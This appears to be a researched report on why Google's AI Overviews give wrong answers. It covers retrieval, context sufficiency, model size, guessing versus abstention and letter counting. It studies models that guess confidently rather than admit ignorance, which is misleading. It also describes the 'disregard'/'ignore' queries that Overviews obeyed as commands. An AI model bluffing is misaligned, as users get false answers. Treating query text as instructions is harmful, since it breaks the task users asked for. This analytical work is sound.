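
An investigator should save the full text of the summary and all its links straight away, then repeat the query several times, because Google can give a different answer seconds later. After that, five checks will usually narrow down the cause:

1. Check how the system read the query. If the summary is about another museum, or answers a question about admission prices, the mistake came before any reading of the evidence. Rewording the query is a quick test.
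2. Check whether the system retrieved the right page. Open every link and look for one that answers the question. If there is none, see whether ordinary search finds one.
3. Check whether the page is correct. This needs a source that doesn't depend on the page, such as the museum itself, because websites copy one another's mistakes.
4. Check whether the model read the page correctly. Find the exact sentence that bears on the claim, and look at the text around it for a second date or name that the model could have picked up instead.
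5. Check whether the claim appears on any page at all, first among the links and then on the wider web.

If a claim in the summary isn't on any web page, the model may have generated it from its parameters, or it may have come from the Knowledge Graph. Businesses and users can submit opening hours directly to the Knowledge Graph, so a wrong closing time could reach a summary without ever being on a web page.

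To test whether a mistake comes from the model's small size, the investigator can give the same page text and question to a small model and a large one, perhaps 20 times each because the output can vary between runs. If both make the mistake about equally often, size is probably not the cause. If only the small one does, a larger model would probably help, at least with that kind of text.

In *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about the feature's early mistakes, Google blamed misread queries, misread nuances of language on the web and a lack of good information. It did not list the model making things up from memory as a cause.

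### Four published errors

Three useful examples come from an audit that the AI company Oumi carried out for The New York Times.

Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview answered that there was no record of his induction. Yet it linked to the organisation's website, which lists 165 inductees since 1998, including Ma, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. The system interpreted the question correctly and found a page that was correct on the point, so this looks like a failure of reading, the fourth check.

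But the model may not have had the whole list. If it got a snippet with 40 of the 165 names, and Ma's was not one of them, it read the snippet correctly. Its mistake was to report that there was no record of Ma because the name was missing from the snippet. An investigator could test this by giving a small model the complete list. If it found Ma every time, a longer snippet would be a better remedy than a larger model.

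The Star reports a similar case from outside the audit. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and read in the Overview that there were no credible reports of the death. Just below it was a Daily Mail article with Hogan's death in the headline. Ordinary search ranking had found the article, so either it never reached the model or the model disregarded it. If the model disregarded it, the most likely reason is that its training data predates Hogan's death.

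The second question in the audit was about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the system found the right tourism website but misread it. The Overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. This case passes the first three checks and fails the fourth.

It is harder to say why the model misread the page. Goldsboro lies on the Neuse, so the page may well mention both rivers, and the model may have attached "west" to the wrong one. It could also have favoured the Neuse because that river must appear near the name Goldsboro far more often in its training text. Replacing the two rivers' names on the page with invented ones would help to separate these explanations. If the model still chose the wrong river, it would be misreading the directions. If the error disappeared, the model's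 memory of the real rivers probably caused it.

The third question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. None of the three links established the date. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella gave no opening date, a travel blog had inexact information, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987.

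The system interpreted the query correctly but does not seem to have found a reliable page, and the only page that gave the year contradicted itself. The year 1987 was on Wikipedia, so the model didn't invent it, but it failed to mention the conflict. Xu and colleagues would label the claim "ambiguous". A larger model might have been more likely to give both years, but it could not have determined from these three pages which was right. Retrieving the Gleaner report would have helped more.

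The fourth error involved instructions rather than evidence. On 22 May 2026 a user on X pointed out that the Overview treated a search for the word "disregard" as an order. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026) shows the reply "Understood. Message disregarded." The words "ignore" and "stop" had the same effect. Android Authority (2026) got a different reply, an offer to ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. It found that "remember", "start", "finished" and "forget" also caused trouble.

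This case fails the first check, so the other four don't matter. The right page was available, since Merriam-Webster's definition of "disregard" appeared further down. The problem is probably that a language model receives Google's instructions, the user's words and the extracts as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to treat the parts differently, but they also train it to obey users. When the whole query is "ignore", almost nothing shows that the user wants a definition. Developers train models of every size this way, so there is little reason to think a larger one would avoid the error.

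Google told MacRumors that Overviews were misinterpreting "action-related queries" and that a fix would come soon. MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) reports that Google's head of search later confirmed that the system had treated "ignore" as a command. The fix does not seem to have addressed the underlying cause. In mid-June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me", which a list of problem words would not have caught, and got an Overview that seemed to be flirting.

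### When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

To measure how often each kind of failure happens, researchers need many questions and a way to tell whether the model had enough to work with. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, provides a way to tell. It defines a text as sufficient for a question if the text supports a plausible and definite answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an out-of-date timetable is sufficient. A text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. The pages about the Marley museum would probably be insufficient, because they gave no basis for choosing between the two years.

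In their example, the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

To apply the definition at scale, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether each text was sufficient to answer its question. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several models on 452 questions from FreshQA, a set about facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotPotQA and Musique, which often require a model to combine several facts. Each question came with up to 6,000 tokens of text. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient text, but raising it to 10,000 made practically no difference. A search engine that pays per token might therefore gain little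 from very long extracts, although these results may not carry over to web search.

The models made mistakes even when the text was sufficient to answer the question. The larger ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually answered correctly in these cases. Smaller models, such as the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, more often gave a wrong answer or declined to answer. This is the study's best evidence that a small model can fail to answer correctly even when the search retrieves the right text.

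When the text was insufficient, the larger models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and Gemma generally did even worse. Retrieval seems to encourage this. Claude declined 84.1% of questions when it had no retrieved text and 52% when it had some. For Gemini the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o it fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text did answer many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any retrieved text makes a model overconfident. The Yo-Yo Ma and Hogan answers might be examples, since in both the Overview made a firm statement when it should have indicated that information was missing.

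If a search engine suppressed the summary whenever the text was insufficient, it would lose many good answers, because the models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Sometimes they filled a gap from memory, and sometimes they guessed on a question with two possible answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. In the better cases, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2 to 10 percentage points. The sufficiency label did not help Gemma on Musique, where that model got only 18.4% right overall. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, and they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

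These are models from 2024, and a current Flash model is far more capable than Gemma 2. The comparison is also not a clean test of size, because Gemma, GPT-4o and Claude come from three companies with different training methods. What carries over best is the separation of two error rates. If *s* is the share of queries with sufficient text, *a* the error rate on those queries and *b* the error rate on the rest, the overall error rate is

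*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose, using invented rates, that retrieval finds sufficient text for 80% of queries. A small model gets 6% of those queries wrong and 40% of the rest, while a large model gets 3% and 35% wrong. The small model's error rate is then 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 40% = 12.8%, and the large model's is 9.4%. If Google kept the small model but improved retrieval until 90% of queries had sufficient text, the error rate would also be 9.4%. With both the large model and the better retrieval, it would be 6.2%. At the original 80%, most of the small model's errors come from the queries with insufficient text, so an auditor who counted only wrong answers could easily blame the model for a failure of retrieval.

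### Whether larger models keep closer to the text

In some summarisation tests, larger models have made more errors than smaller ones, although Gemma's results suggest that larger models read more reliably. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a public leaderboard on which each model summarises documents using only the text supplied. Another model then checks whether each summary contains anything the document doesn't support. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a harder version with more than 7,700 articles. On this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models at the time, had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest large model.

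Those two models differ in generation and in reasoning as well as in size. An earlier Vectara comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, but R1 had extra training to reason at length before answering. In early 2025 R1 had an error rate of 14.3%, against 3.9% for V3. Size can't explain that difference, so reasoning training is the likely cause. A model trained to reason may add background facts or conclusions that aren't in the document. The test measures unsupported claims, so it counts these additions as errors even though some will be true.

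Longer summaries are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one, and a summary with 15 claims has a 14% chance. A model that writes short summaries and copies the document's wording will look more faithful than one that writes long summaries, even if both have the same error rate per claim.

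Summarising one document is also easier than answering a question from eight snippets that may disagree. Joren and colleagues found that some errors models made even with sufficient text came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. Reasoning ought to help with those, and could help a model go through 165 names or work out which of two rivers is farther west. So for a search engine, reasoning probably removes some misreadings and adds some unsupported claims, and the balance depends on the questions people ask. Google's upgrade fits this pattern, since Oumi's audit found that Overviews became more accurate with Gemini 3 while their links supported the correct answers less often.

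A summary that is perfectly faithful to its sources can still be wrong, because it repeats their mistakes. A model that also draws on what it learned in training might detect signs that a tourist listing is old, but it might equally replace the Little River with the Neuse. Training a model to rely more on the retrieved text will tend to reduce wrong substitutions like this but increase the number of mistakes it copies from its sources, so the right amount of reliance depends on how good the retrieved pages are.

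## Testing how much a smaller model knows and whether it admits ignorance

When no retrieved page answers the question, the model can answer from its parameters or decline to answer. The number of wrong answers then depends on how many facts the model stores and how readily it guesses. Model size strongly affects how many facts it stores, but guessing depends much more on training than on size.

### Why fewer parameters hold fewer facts

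Outsiders can't easily count the facts in a commercial model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem by training models of many sizes on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They then measured how much of this information the models could reproduce. The models stored about two bits of information per parameter, whatever their size, if each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 repetitions, they stored about one bit per parameter.

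A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one day out of two centuries takes about 16 bits. If each parameter stores 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most 2 billion / 16 = 125 million dates, and a model with ten billion could hold ten times as many. Real models hold far fewer because they also store grammar, programming and other knowledge.

Language models are less accurate on facts that appear in few training documents, and most facts appear on the web fewer than 1,000 times. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% right with around ten such documents and more than 55% with 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without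 some of the documents, its accuracy on the matching questions fell, which suggests that the documents caused the difference. Larger models did better, but the researchers estimated that a model would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few documents.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested language models with about 14,000 questions on subjects of varying popularity. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects and improved little on obscure ones, where retrieval helped much more than size did.

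Small and large models probably differ most in their knowledge of moderately obscure facts. Every current model can name the capital of France, and probably none has memorised the winter hours of a small lighthouse museum. A fact between these extremes is that Tommy Morgan played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, which Wikipedia mentions but few other pages are likely to.

Training dates complicate the comparison, because a model of any size lacks facts newer than its training data. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025.

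Price is only a rough guide to a model's number of parameters. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Such a model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token, so it can store a lot of facts and still be fairly cheap to run. Google doesn't disclose how many parameters Flash has, so outsiders who compare it with Pro can only assume that Flash is smaller.

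### When a guess pays

Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away *L* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering has a positive expected score only when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the reward for a right one. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, *L* is 1, and the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% at *L* = 3 and 90% at *L* = 9. If *L* were 1,000 for a question about the dose of a medicine, the threshold would be 99.9%.

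Most benchmarks count only right answers, which sets *L* to 0. The threshold is then also 0, so a model should always guess. A model that can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and has a one in five chance of guessing each of the others correctly, scores 600 if it abstains on the others and about 680 if it guesses. But guessing also produces about 320 wrong answers. With *L* at 1, guessing would lower its score from 600 to about 360.

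Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a main reason models still make things up is that developers train and select them to do well on benchmarks that reward a confident guess over "I don't know". The paper proposes that ordinary benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in their instructions, so that a model can work out when to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, also criticizes this kind of grading but adds that guessing is less of a problem in other kinds of work. A programmer, for example, may welcome an attempt at a new feature even if it turns out not to work.

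The rule also requires the model to roughly estimate *p*, and a small model isn't obviously worse at this. OpenAI's summary of the paper gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline, while a model that has learned a little must judge whether it knows enough to answer.

Training can greatly change how often a small model declines to answer, as two of OpenAI's models illustrate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, includes 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. o4-mini got 20.4% right and declined 10.5%, so it got about 69% wrong. GPT-5 mini, released a few months later, got only 16.0% right but declined 67.6%, so it got about 16% wrong.

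### Measuring guesses separately from knowledge

Artificial Analysis designed a benchmark to test both how much a model knows and whether it admits ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *L* is 1 and abstentions don't affect it. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

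The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate's name has misled people. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, which means that the model gave a wrong answer to 91% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 91% of all its answers were false. If it answered half the questions correctly, about 45% of its responses would be wrong. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and never declined to answer the rest would have a rate of 100% but be wrong 5% of the time.

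In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The tests ran Astra and Opus at maximum reasoning effort and the two Gemini models at a "high" setting, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

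All four are large, expensive models, so size can't explain why one of them guesses about fifteen times as readily as another.

A model that knows less can therefore give fewer wrong answers. For example, a small model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses on 10% of the rest would be wrong on 7% of all questions (0.70 × 0.10). A large model that knows 60% and guesses on 59% of the rest would be wrong on 24% (0.40 × 0.59). The large model gives twice as many right answers but more than three times as many wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, the large model does better if *L* is below about 1.8, and the small model does better if *L* is above that. Most people would presumably want the large model for film trivia and the small one for drug interactions.

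Real models show the same trade-off. Carbon's main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Opus 5.5's score of 48 and rate of 50% imply roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus knew more answers, but Carbon scored higher because it guessed less often when it didn't know.

Developers now have some reason to reduce guessing, because a low hallucination rate on this test raises a model's score on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which they like to quote when they release a model. The hallucination rate counts for only 5% of the index, though, while the share of right answers counts for 10%.

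### Gemini scores by tier

Google's models are the ones that matter most for AI Overviews, and the published figures for them are patchy. In this table, the SimpleQA Verified and FACTS columns give the percentage of right answers without search, and a dash marks a missing figure:

| Gemini model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS, from memory | AA-Omniscience score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
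| 2.5 Flash | – | 30.6% | – | – |
| 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 63.2% | – | – |
| 3 Flash | – | – | – | 91% |
| 3 Pro | 72.1% | 76.4% | – | – |
| 3.5 Flash | – | – | 23 | – |
| 3.1 Pro | – | – | 33 | – |
| 4 Carbon | – | – | 54 | 11% |
| 4 Argon | – | – | – | 4% |

SimpleQA Verified is Google's cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual answers. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the questions were first chosen to be hard for GPT-4 and later partly filtered to be hard for newer models too. FACTS is even harder for small models, because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models all failed. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they would greatly overstate how often a model gets everyday searches wrong.

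The clearest comparison is between 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, which belong to the same generation. Pro answered twice as many questions correctly. A year later, the gap seems to have narrowed, since 3.5 Flash scored ten points below 3.1 Pro on AA-Omniscience in May 2026. But that score reflects both knowledge and guessing, so Flash could have had nearly as much knowledge and guessed more. TechRadar criticised Gemini 3 Flash for bluffing but reported that it still tested as the most accurate model, which would be surprising if cheaper models always had much less knowledge.

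Gemini 4's scores come from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and the scores of 23 and 33 predate that version. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version, so Gemini 4 has probably improved by more than the table shows.

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The two models came out only three months apart, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so Google is unlikely to have achieved this by making the model much larger. More likely, it changed the training so that the model declined to answer more often.

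The table omits 3.5 Flash-Lite, which may write most Overviews, and Hydrogen, which handles the hardest Overview questions. Flash-Lite's model card reports tests of programming, computer use, chart reading and long documents, but none of how many facts it can recall. Google has claimed that Hydrogen invents much less than its predecessor, but a model can do that by declining more questions, without recalling any more facts.

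### What retrieval adds

Critics of AI Overviews sometimes cite an internal Google test that reportedly found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time. The Particle.news digest *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* attributes the figure to separate reporting and includes Google's reply that Overviews do better than the model on its own.

The 28% figure closely matches a result Google had already published. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly without search, which leaves 27.9%. If the 28% comes from this result, it includes questions the model declined to answer as well as those it got wrong. It also describes performance on questions people chose for their difficulty.

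The figure is more useful as a baseline for retrieval. Oumi's audit put SimpleQA questions to Google Search and found that Overviews were right 91% of the time after the move to Gemini 3. A drop from 28% not right to 9% would mean that retrieval removed about two-thirds of the failures. This estimate is rough because the audit used the original SimpleQA, not the cleaned-up selection. The Overviews may also have come from a Flash model instead of Pro, and if that model knew less than Pro, retrieval removed an even larger share of the failures.

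Retrieval helps less when a question needs several steps. In one part of the FACTS tests, Cheng and colleagues replaced the subject of simple questions with a description, so that "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" might become "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models of the time got 30% of these right without search and 38% with it. A page that gives Lennon's birthplace is easy to find, but the model first has to work out that the question is about him.

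### Whether the small model is to blame

The 2.5 Flash model failed on many more questions than 2.5 Pro in tests without the web pages that a search engine provides. The gap therefore may not mean that Overviews make mistakes because Google runs them on a cheap model.

To settle the matter, researchers could extend the small-versus-large test for a single wrong summary to several thousand real queries. They would save the extracts that the search engine retrieves for each query, then give the query and extracts to Flash-Lite, Flash and a large Gemini 4 model with the same instructions. They would then count each model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Any difference must come from the models, because nothing else changes. A further round should let each model choose its own searches.

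The researchers would need about 2,900 queries per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 9% error rate from a 7% one, if each model had its own set of queries. Giving every model the same queries would usually reduce that number.

Cheng and colleagues came fairly close to the second round of this experiment. They gave models 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without the web, such as which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model had the same search engine, Brave, and the same description of how to use it. This table sets the results for three pairs of models beside their results from memory. Each wrong-answer figure is what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions, so the memory column may include a few responses that the grader couldn't classify:

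| Model | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with search | Wrong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 64.3% | 60.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 33.6% | 75.3% | 19.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 11.8% |

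When answering from memory, the large models got 33 to 43 percentage points more questions right than cheaper models from the same families. With search, the gap was 4 to 10 points. The memory and search columns use different questions, so they don't show exactly how much search helps any one model, but a small model's lack of stored facts matters much less once it can look things up.

Surprisingly, with search, the cheaper model in every pair gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined to answer more often. Flash declined 21.5% of the questions and Pro 12.6%. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the cheaper model has the better net result in all three pairs.

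In these tests, the main drawback of using a smaller model was missing answers. A search engine could handle these fairly easily by leaving out the summary when the model declines, since the user still has the ordinary links. But a company that tuned its small model to produce a summary for every query could turn many of those abstentions into wrong answers.

These results have three limitations. The models chose their own searches, so some of the difference within a pair may come from the pages each one found. The researchers also removed every question that 2.5 Flash could answer without search, which makes Flash look somewhat worse than it would on an unfiltered set. Finally, the questions are much harder than most searches. Someone who wants a shop's closing time needs only one good page, and a cheap model might handle that about as well as an expensive one.

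Another part of FACTS did give every model the same documents, and required long answers based only on them. The cheaper models scored lower, by 4 points for Gemini and about 11 for the other two pairs. This is some evidence that small models lose accuracy even when given the right page. But the score measures whether the document supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored no better than 2.5 Flash.

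Accuracy also differed more between generations than between tiers. With search, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right, 20 points more than 2.5 Pro, which was only 4 points ahead of the cheaper 2.5 Flash. Someone who compared 2.5 Flash with 3 Pro would see a 24-point gap and could easily attribute all of it to Flash being a cheaper model.

Even with the pages held fixed, a test of Flash against Pro wouldn't fully isolate the effect of size, because the two were trained differently and may reason for different lengths of time. They may not even differ much in cost, since the Intelligence Index tests cost more to run on 3.5 Flash than on 3.1 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. These differences hardly matter for Google's choice of model, because it has to choose between whole products. To measure the effect of parameter count alone, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on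 the same data in the same way.

The biggest gap in the FACTS results is that Cheng and colleagues' comparison leaves out the most relevant small model, Flash-Lite, which is a tier below Flash. Flash-Lite might decline to answer as sensibly as GPT-5 mini or guess as freely as Gemini 3 Flash. Google could find out within days by running saved queries and extracts through Flash-Lite and Argon. Outsiders can buy access to both models, but they can't see which extracts Google's system passes to the model in Search.

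## Handling questions that ask for counting or spelling

In May 2026, AI Overviews told users that there were two p's in "Google", though counting them requires no web page or obscure fact. After TechCrunch reported the mistake, a writer tried the search himself for PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*. He describes getting the same answer in Chrome, where the Overview later disappeared, and in Firefox, where it was still appearing when he wrote. When he asked how many r's there are in "enigmatic", the Overview answered one and then spelled the word correctly, without an r.

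Sometimes the spelling was wrong too. TechRound, a British news site, repeats more of TechCrunch's examples, including an Overview that spelled "journalism" as "j o u r n a d i s m" and another that correctly counted one p in the US president's surname but spelled it "t r p u m". *Google's new AI Mode in Search is failing basic spelling tests* (Drecksler, 2026) collects similar posts from social media, including one in which Google's AI counted two l's in "Google" and respelled it "Goolle". One user said that short words such as "town" and "bottle" came back misspelled about two-thirds of the time.

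Google told TechCrunch that "counting within words has been a known challenge for LLMs" (large language models) and that it was working on a fix. Google had expanded AI Mode about a week earlier, so people connected the errors with the new features. Drecksler reports that a Google spokesperson said the errors were unrelated to the features, but he doesn't say which outlet received the statement. Google gave MacRumors a similar answer about the separate "disregard" bug.

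The statement is plausible, because Overviews had trouble with spelling well before May 2026. Around the time Google launched AI Mode, the marketing agency Peripheral asked Google how to spell 500 common English words backwards. The Overviews got 52% of them wrong. They correctly reversed only a quarter of the words with seven or more letters, and repeating a search often produced a different wrong spelling.

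By the time TechRound wrote about the p's, the Overview correctly answered zero. It added that the question was "famously tricky" and that Google's own AI had been known to get it wrong. The system had probably retrieved news articles about the mistake, so it may have answered correctly without being any better at counting letters. Words that haven't been in the news would be a better test of the fix.

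### Why the model doesn't see the letters

Before a language model processes a query, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, show how this works for Gemma 4, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. Its tokenizer cuts "undeclared" into three tokens:

unde | cl | ared

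The model receives the word "undeclared" as three numbers, say 18204, 565 and 1923 (invented for this example), which stand for "unde", "cl" and "ared". The number 18204 doesn't show that its token has four letters or ends in e. To count the e's, the model has to have learned in training that "unde" has one, "cl" has none and "ared" has one, and then add them up. To give the word's length, it has to add 4, 2 and 4. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 answered 11 instead of 10.

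A model learns a good deal about letters indirectly, from clues in its training text such as misspellings, rhymes and words spelled out with hyphens. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that a model has an encoding of what "the" means but "does not know about 'T,' 'H,' 'E.'" He is right about what the model receives as input, but his statement understates what it learns.

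Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested whether models with 2 to 9 billion parameters internally represent how many times a given letter occurs in a word. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict this count. In most layers the probe was right more than 80% of the time, even for words it had not been trained on. But when the models had to answer immediately, they were right only about a third of the time, as random guessing among 1, 2 and 3 would be. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1".

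The researchers then traced the probability of each answer through the model's layers and found that, in the last layers, it shifted away from the correct count and towards the model's usual guess. So these models may fail partly because they don't use what they have learned about letters. However, a probe can find information that the model can't use. The models also date from 2024.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the error comes from tokens. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. A tokenizer cuts random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for the English words, so fewer letters are hidden inside each token. If tokens cause the errors, models should give the lengths of random strings more accurately, and most did. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 97% of random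 strings and 79% of English words. But the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did better on the English words.

Uzan and Pinter (2025) found in *CharBench* that the number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to whether a model counted a letter correctly. Errors depended more on the word's length and how often the letter occurred. Tokens mattered more when a model had to locate a letter in a word, and accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. These results are compatible because finding a letter's position or a word's total length requires the exact length of each token, while counting one letter doesn't.

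Developers could have models read single letters instead of tokens, but the English words in Larni and colleagues' test would then take about three times as many units to process. That would be expensive for a search engine that pays for every unit. It might not solve the problem either, since *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports that existing models that work without tokens also struggle with such tasks. Sheridan Feucht, who studies how language models work internally at Northeastern University, told TechCrunch that there is probably no perfect tokenizer.

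### Spelling the word before counting

When tokens hide a word's letters, a model can get around this by spelling the word out, as in "G, o, o, g, l, e", before it gives a number. Each letter is then usually its own token, and the model can go through them one at a time.

The order of spelling and counting matters because a model chooses each token based on the text before it. In the "enigmatic" answer, the Overview gave the count before the letters, so the correct spelling came too late to affect the count. If it had spelled the word first, it would probably have answered zero.

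Writing the letters out fails if the model gets them wrong, as it did with "journadism". Small models used to be very bad at this step. Hou and colleagues asked models to turn a text into a log of the keys someone would press to type it. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, got 86% right, while versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters got 2% and 13%. The log's unfamiliar format may have caused some of these failures.

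Reasoning models often spell words out without being asked. Hou and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 break tokens into single characters in the text it wrote before answering.

Running code is more reliable than having the model count. In Python, `"google".count("p")` returns 0 because the program works directly on the letters. The model can still fail to use code when a question calls for it, or copy the word or letter incorrectly.

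These methods differ greatly in time and expense. Spelling out "Google" takes about a dozen tokens, which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would write in about 0.03 seconds, so speed is a poor reason to skip this step. Code takes longer because the model has to wait for the program to run before continuing, and the search engine needs a secure place to run it. Reasoning can take much longer still. On one set of tasks in Hou and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini used an average of 24,118 tokens at high effort. Flash-Lite would need 69 seconds to write that many, at a cost of 6 cents.

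A search engine built for speed might well turn off reasoning and running code for questions that look easy, such as how many p's are in "Google". Google did not say in its statement to TechCrunch whether AI Overviews used either for these searches.

### Letter counting by model size and reasoning effort

Uzan and Pinter gave seven models questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters and told them to answer with only a number, so they couldn't write out the letters first. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89.5% of the time, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini did so 82.5% of the time. But the 7-billion-parameter Mistral got 71.7% right, ten percentage points more than a Llama model ten times its size.

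Mistral's score seems too high for a model in the size range that Datta and colleagues found to be guessing. This is probably because most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answers "1" will often be right. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply as the true count rose, which fits this explanation. Datta and colleagues used equal numbers of words with one, two and three occurrences, so always answering "1" scored only 33%. The same tendency could explain why Overviews counted one r in "enigmatic" and one in "poop", but not why it counted two p's in "Google".

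Larni and colleagues tested newer models, all with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and Hou and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning. This table gives the clearest comparisons from the three studies:

| Models compared | Task | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | Count a given letter | 82.5% → 89.5% | Uzan and Pinter |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | Find a letter's last position | 27.1% → 63.1% | Uzan and Pinter |
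| Qwen3.5 with 2 → 9 → 27 billion parameters | Give a string's length | 69.8% → 88.0% → 95.8% | Larni and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6, reasoning off → on | Give a string's length | 98.0% → 100% | Larni and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6, reasoning off → on | Recognise a palindrome | 95.2% → 88.6% | Larni and colleagues |
| o4-mini, low → high effort | Convert DNA, RNA or protein sequences | 86% → 98% | Hou and colleagues |
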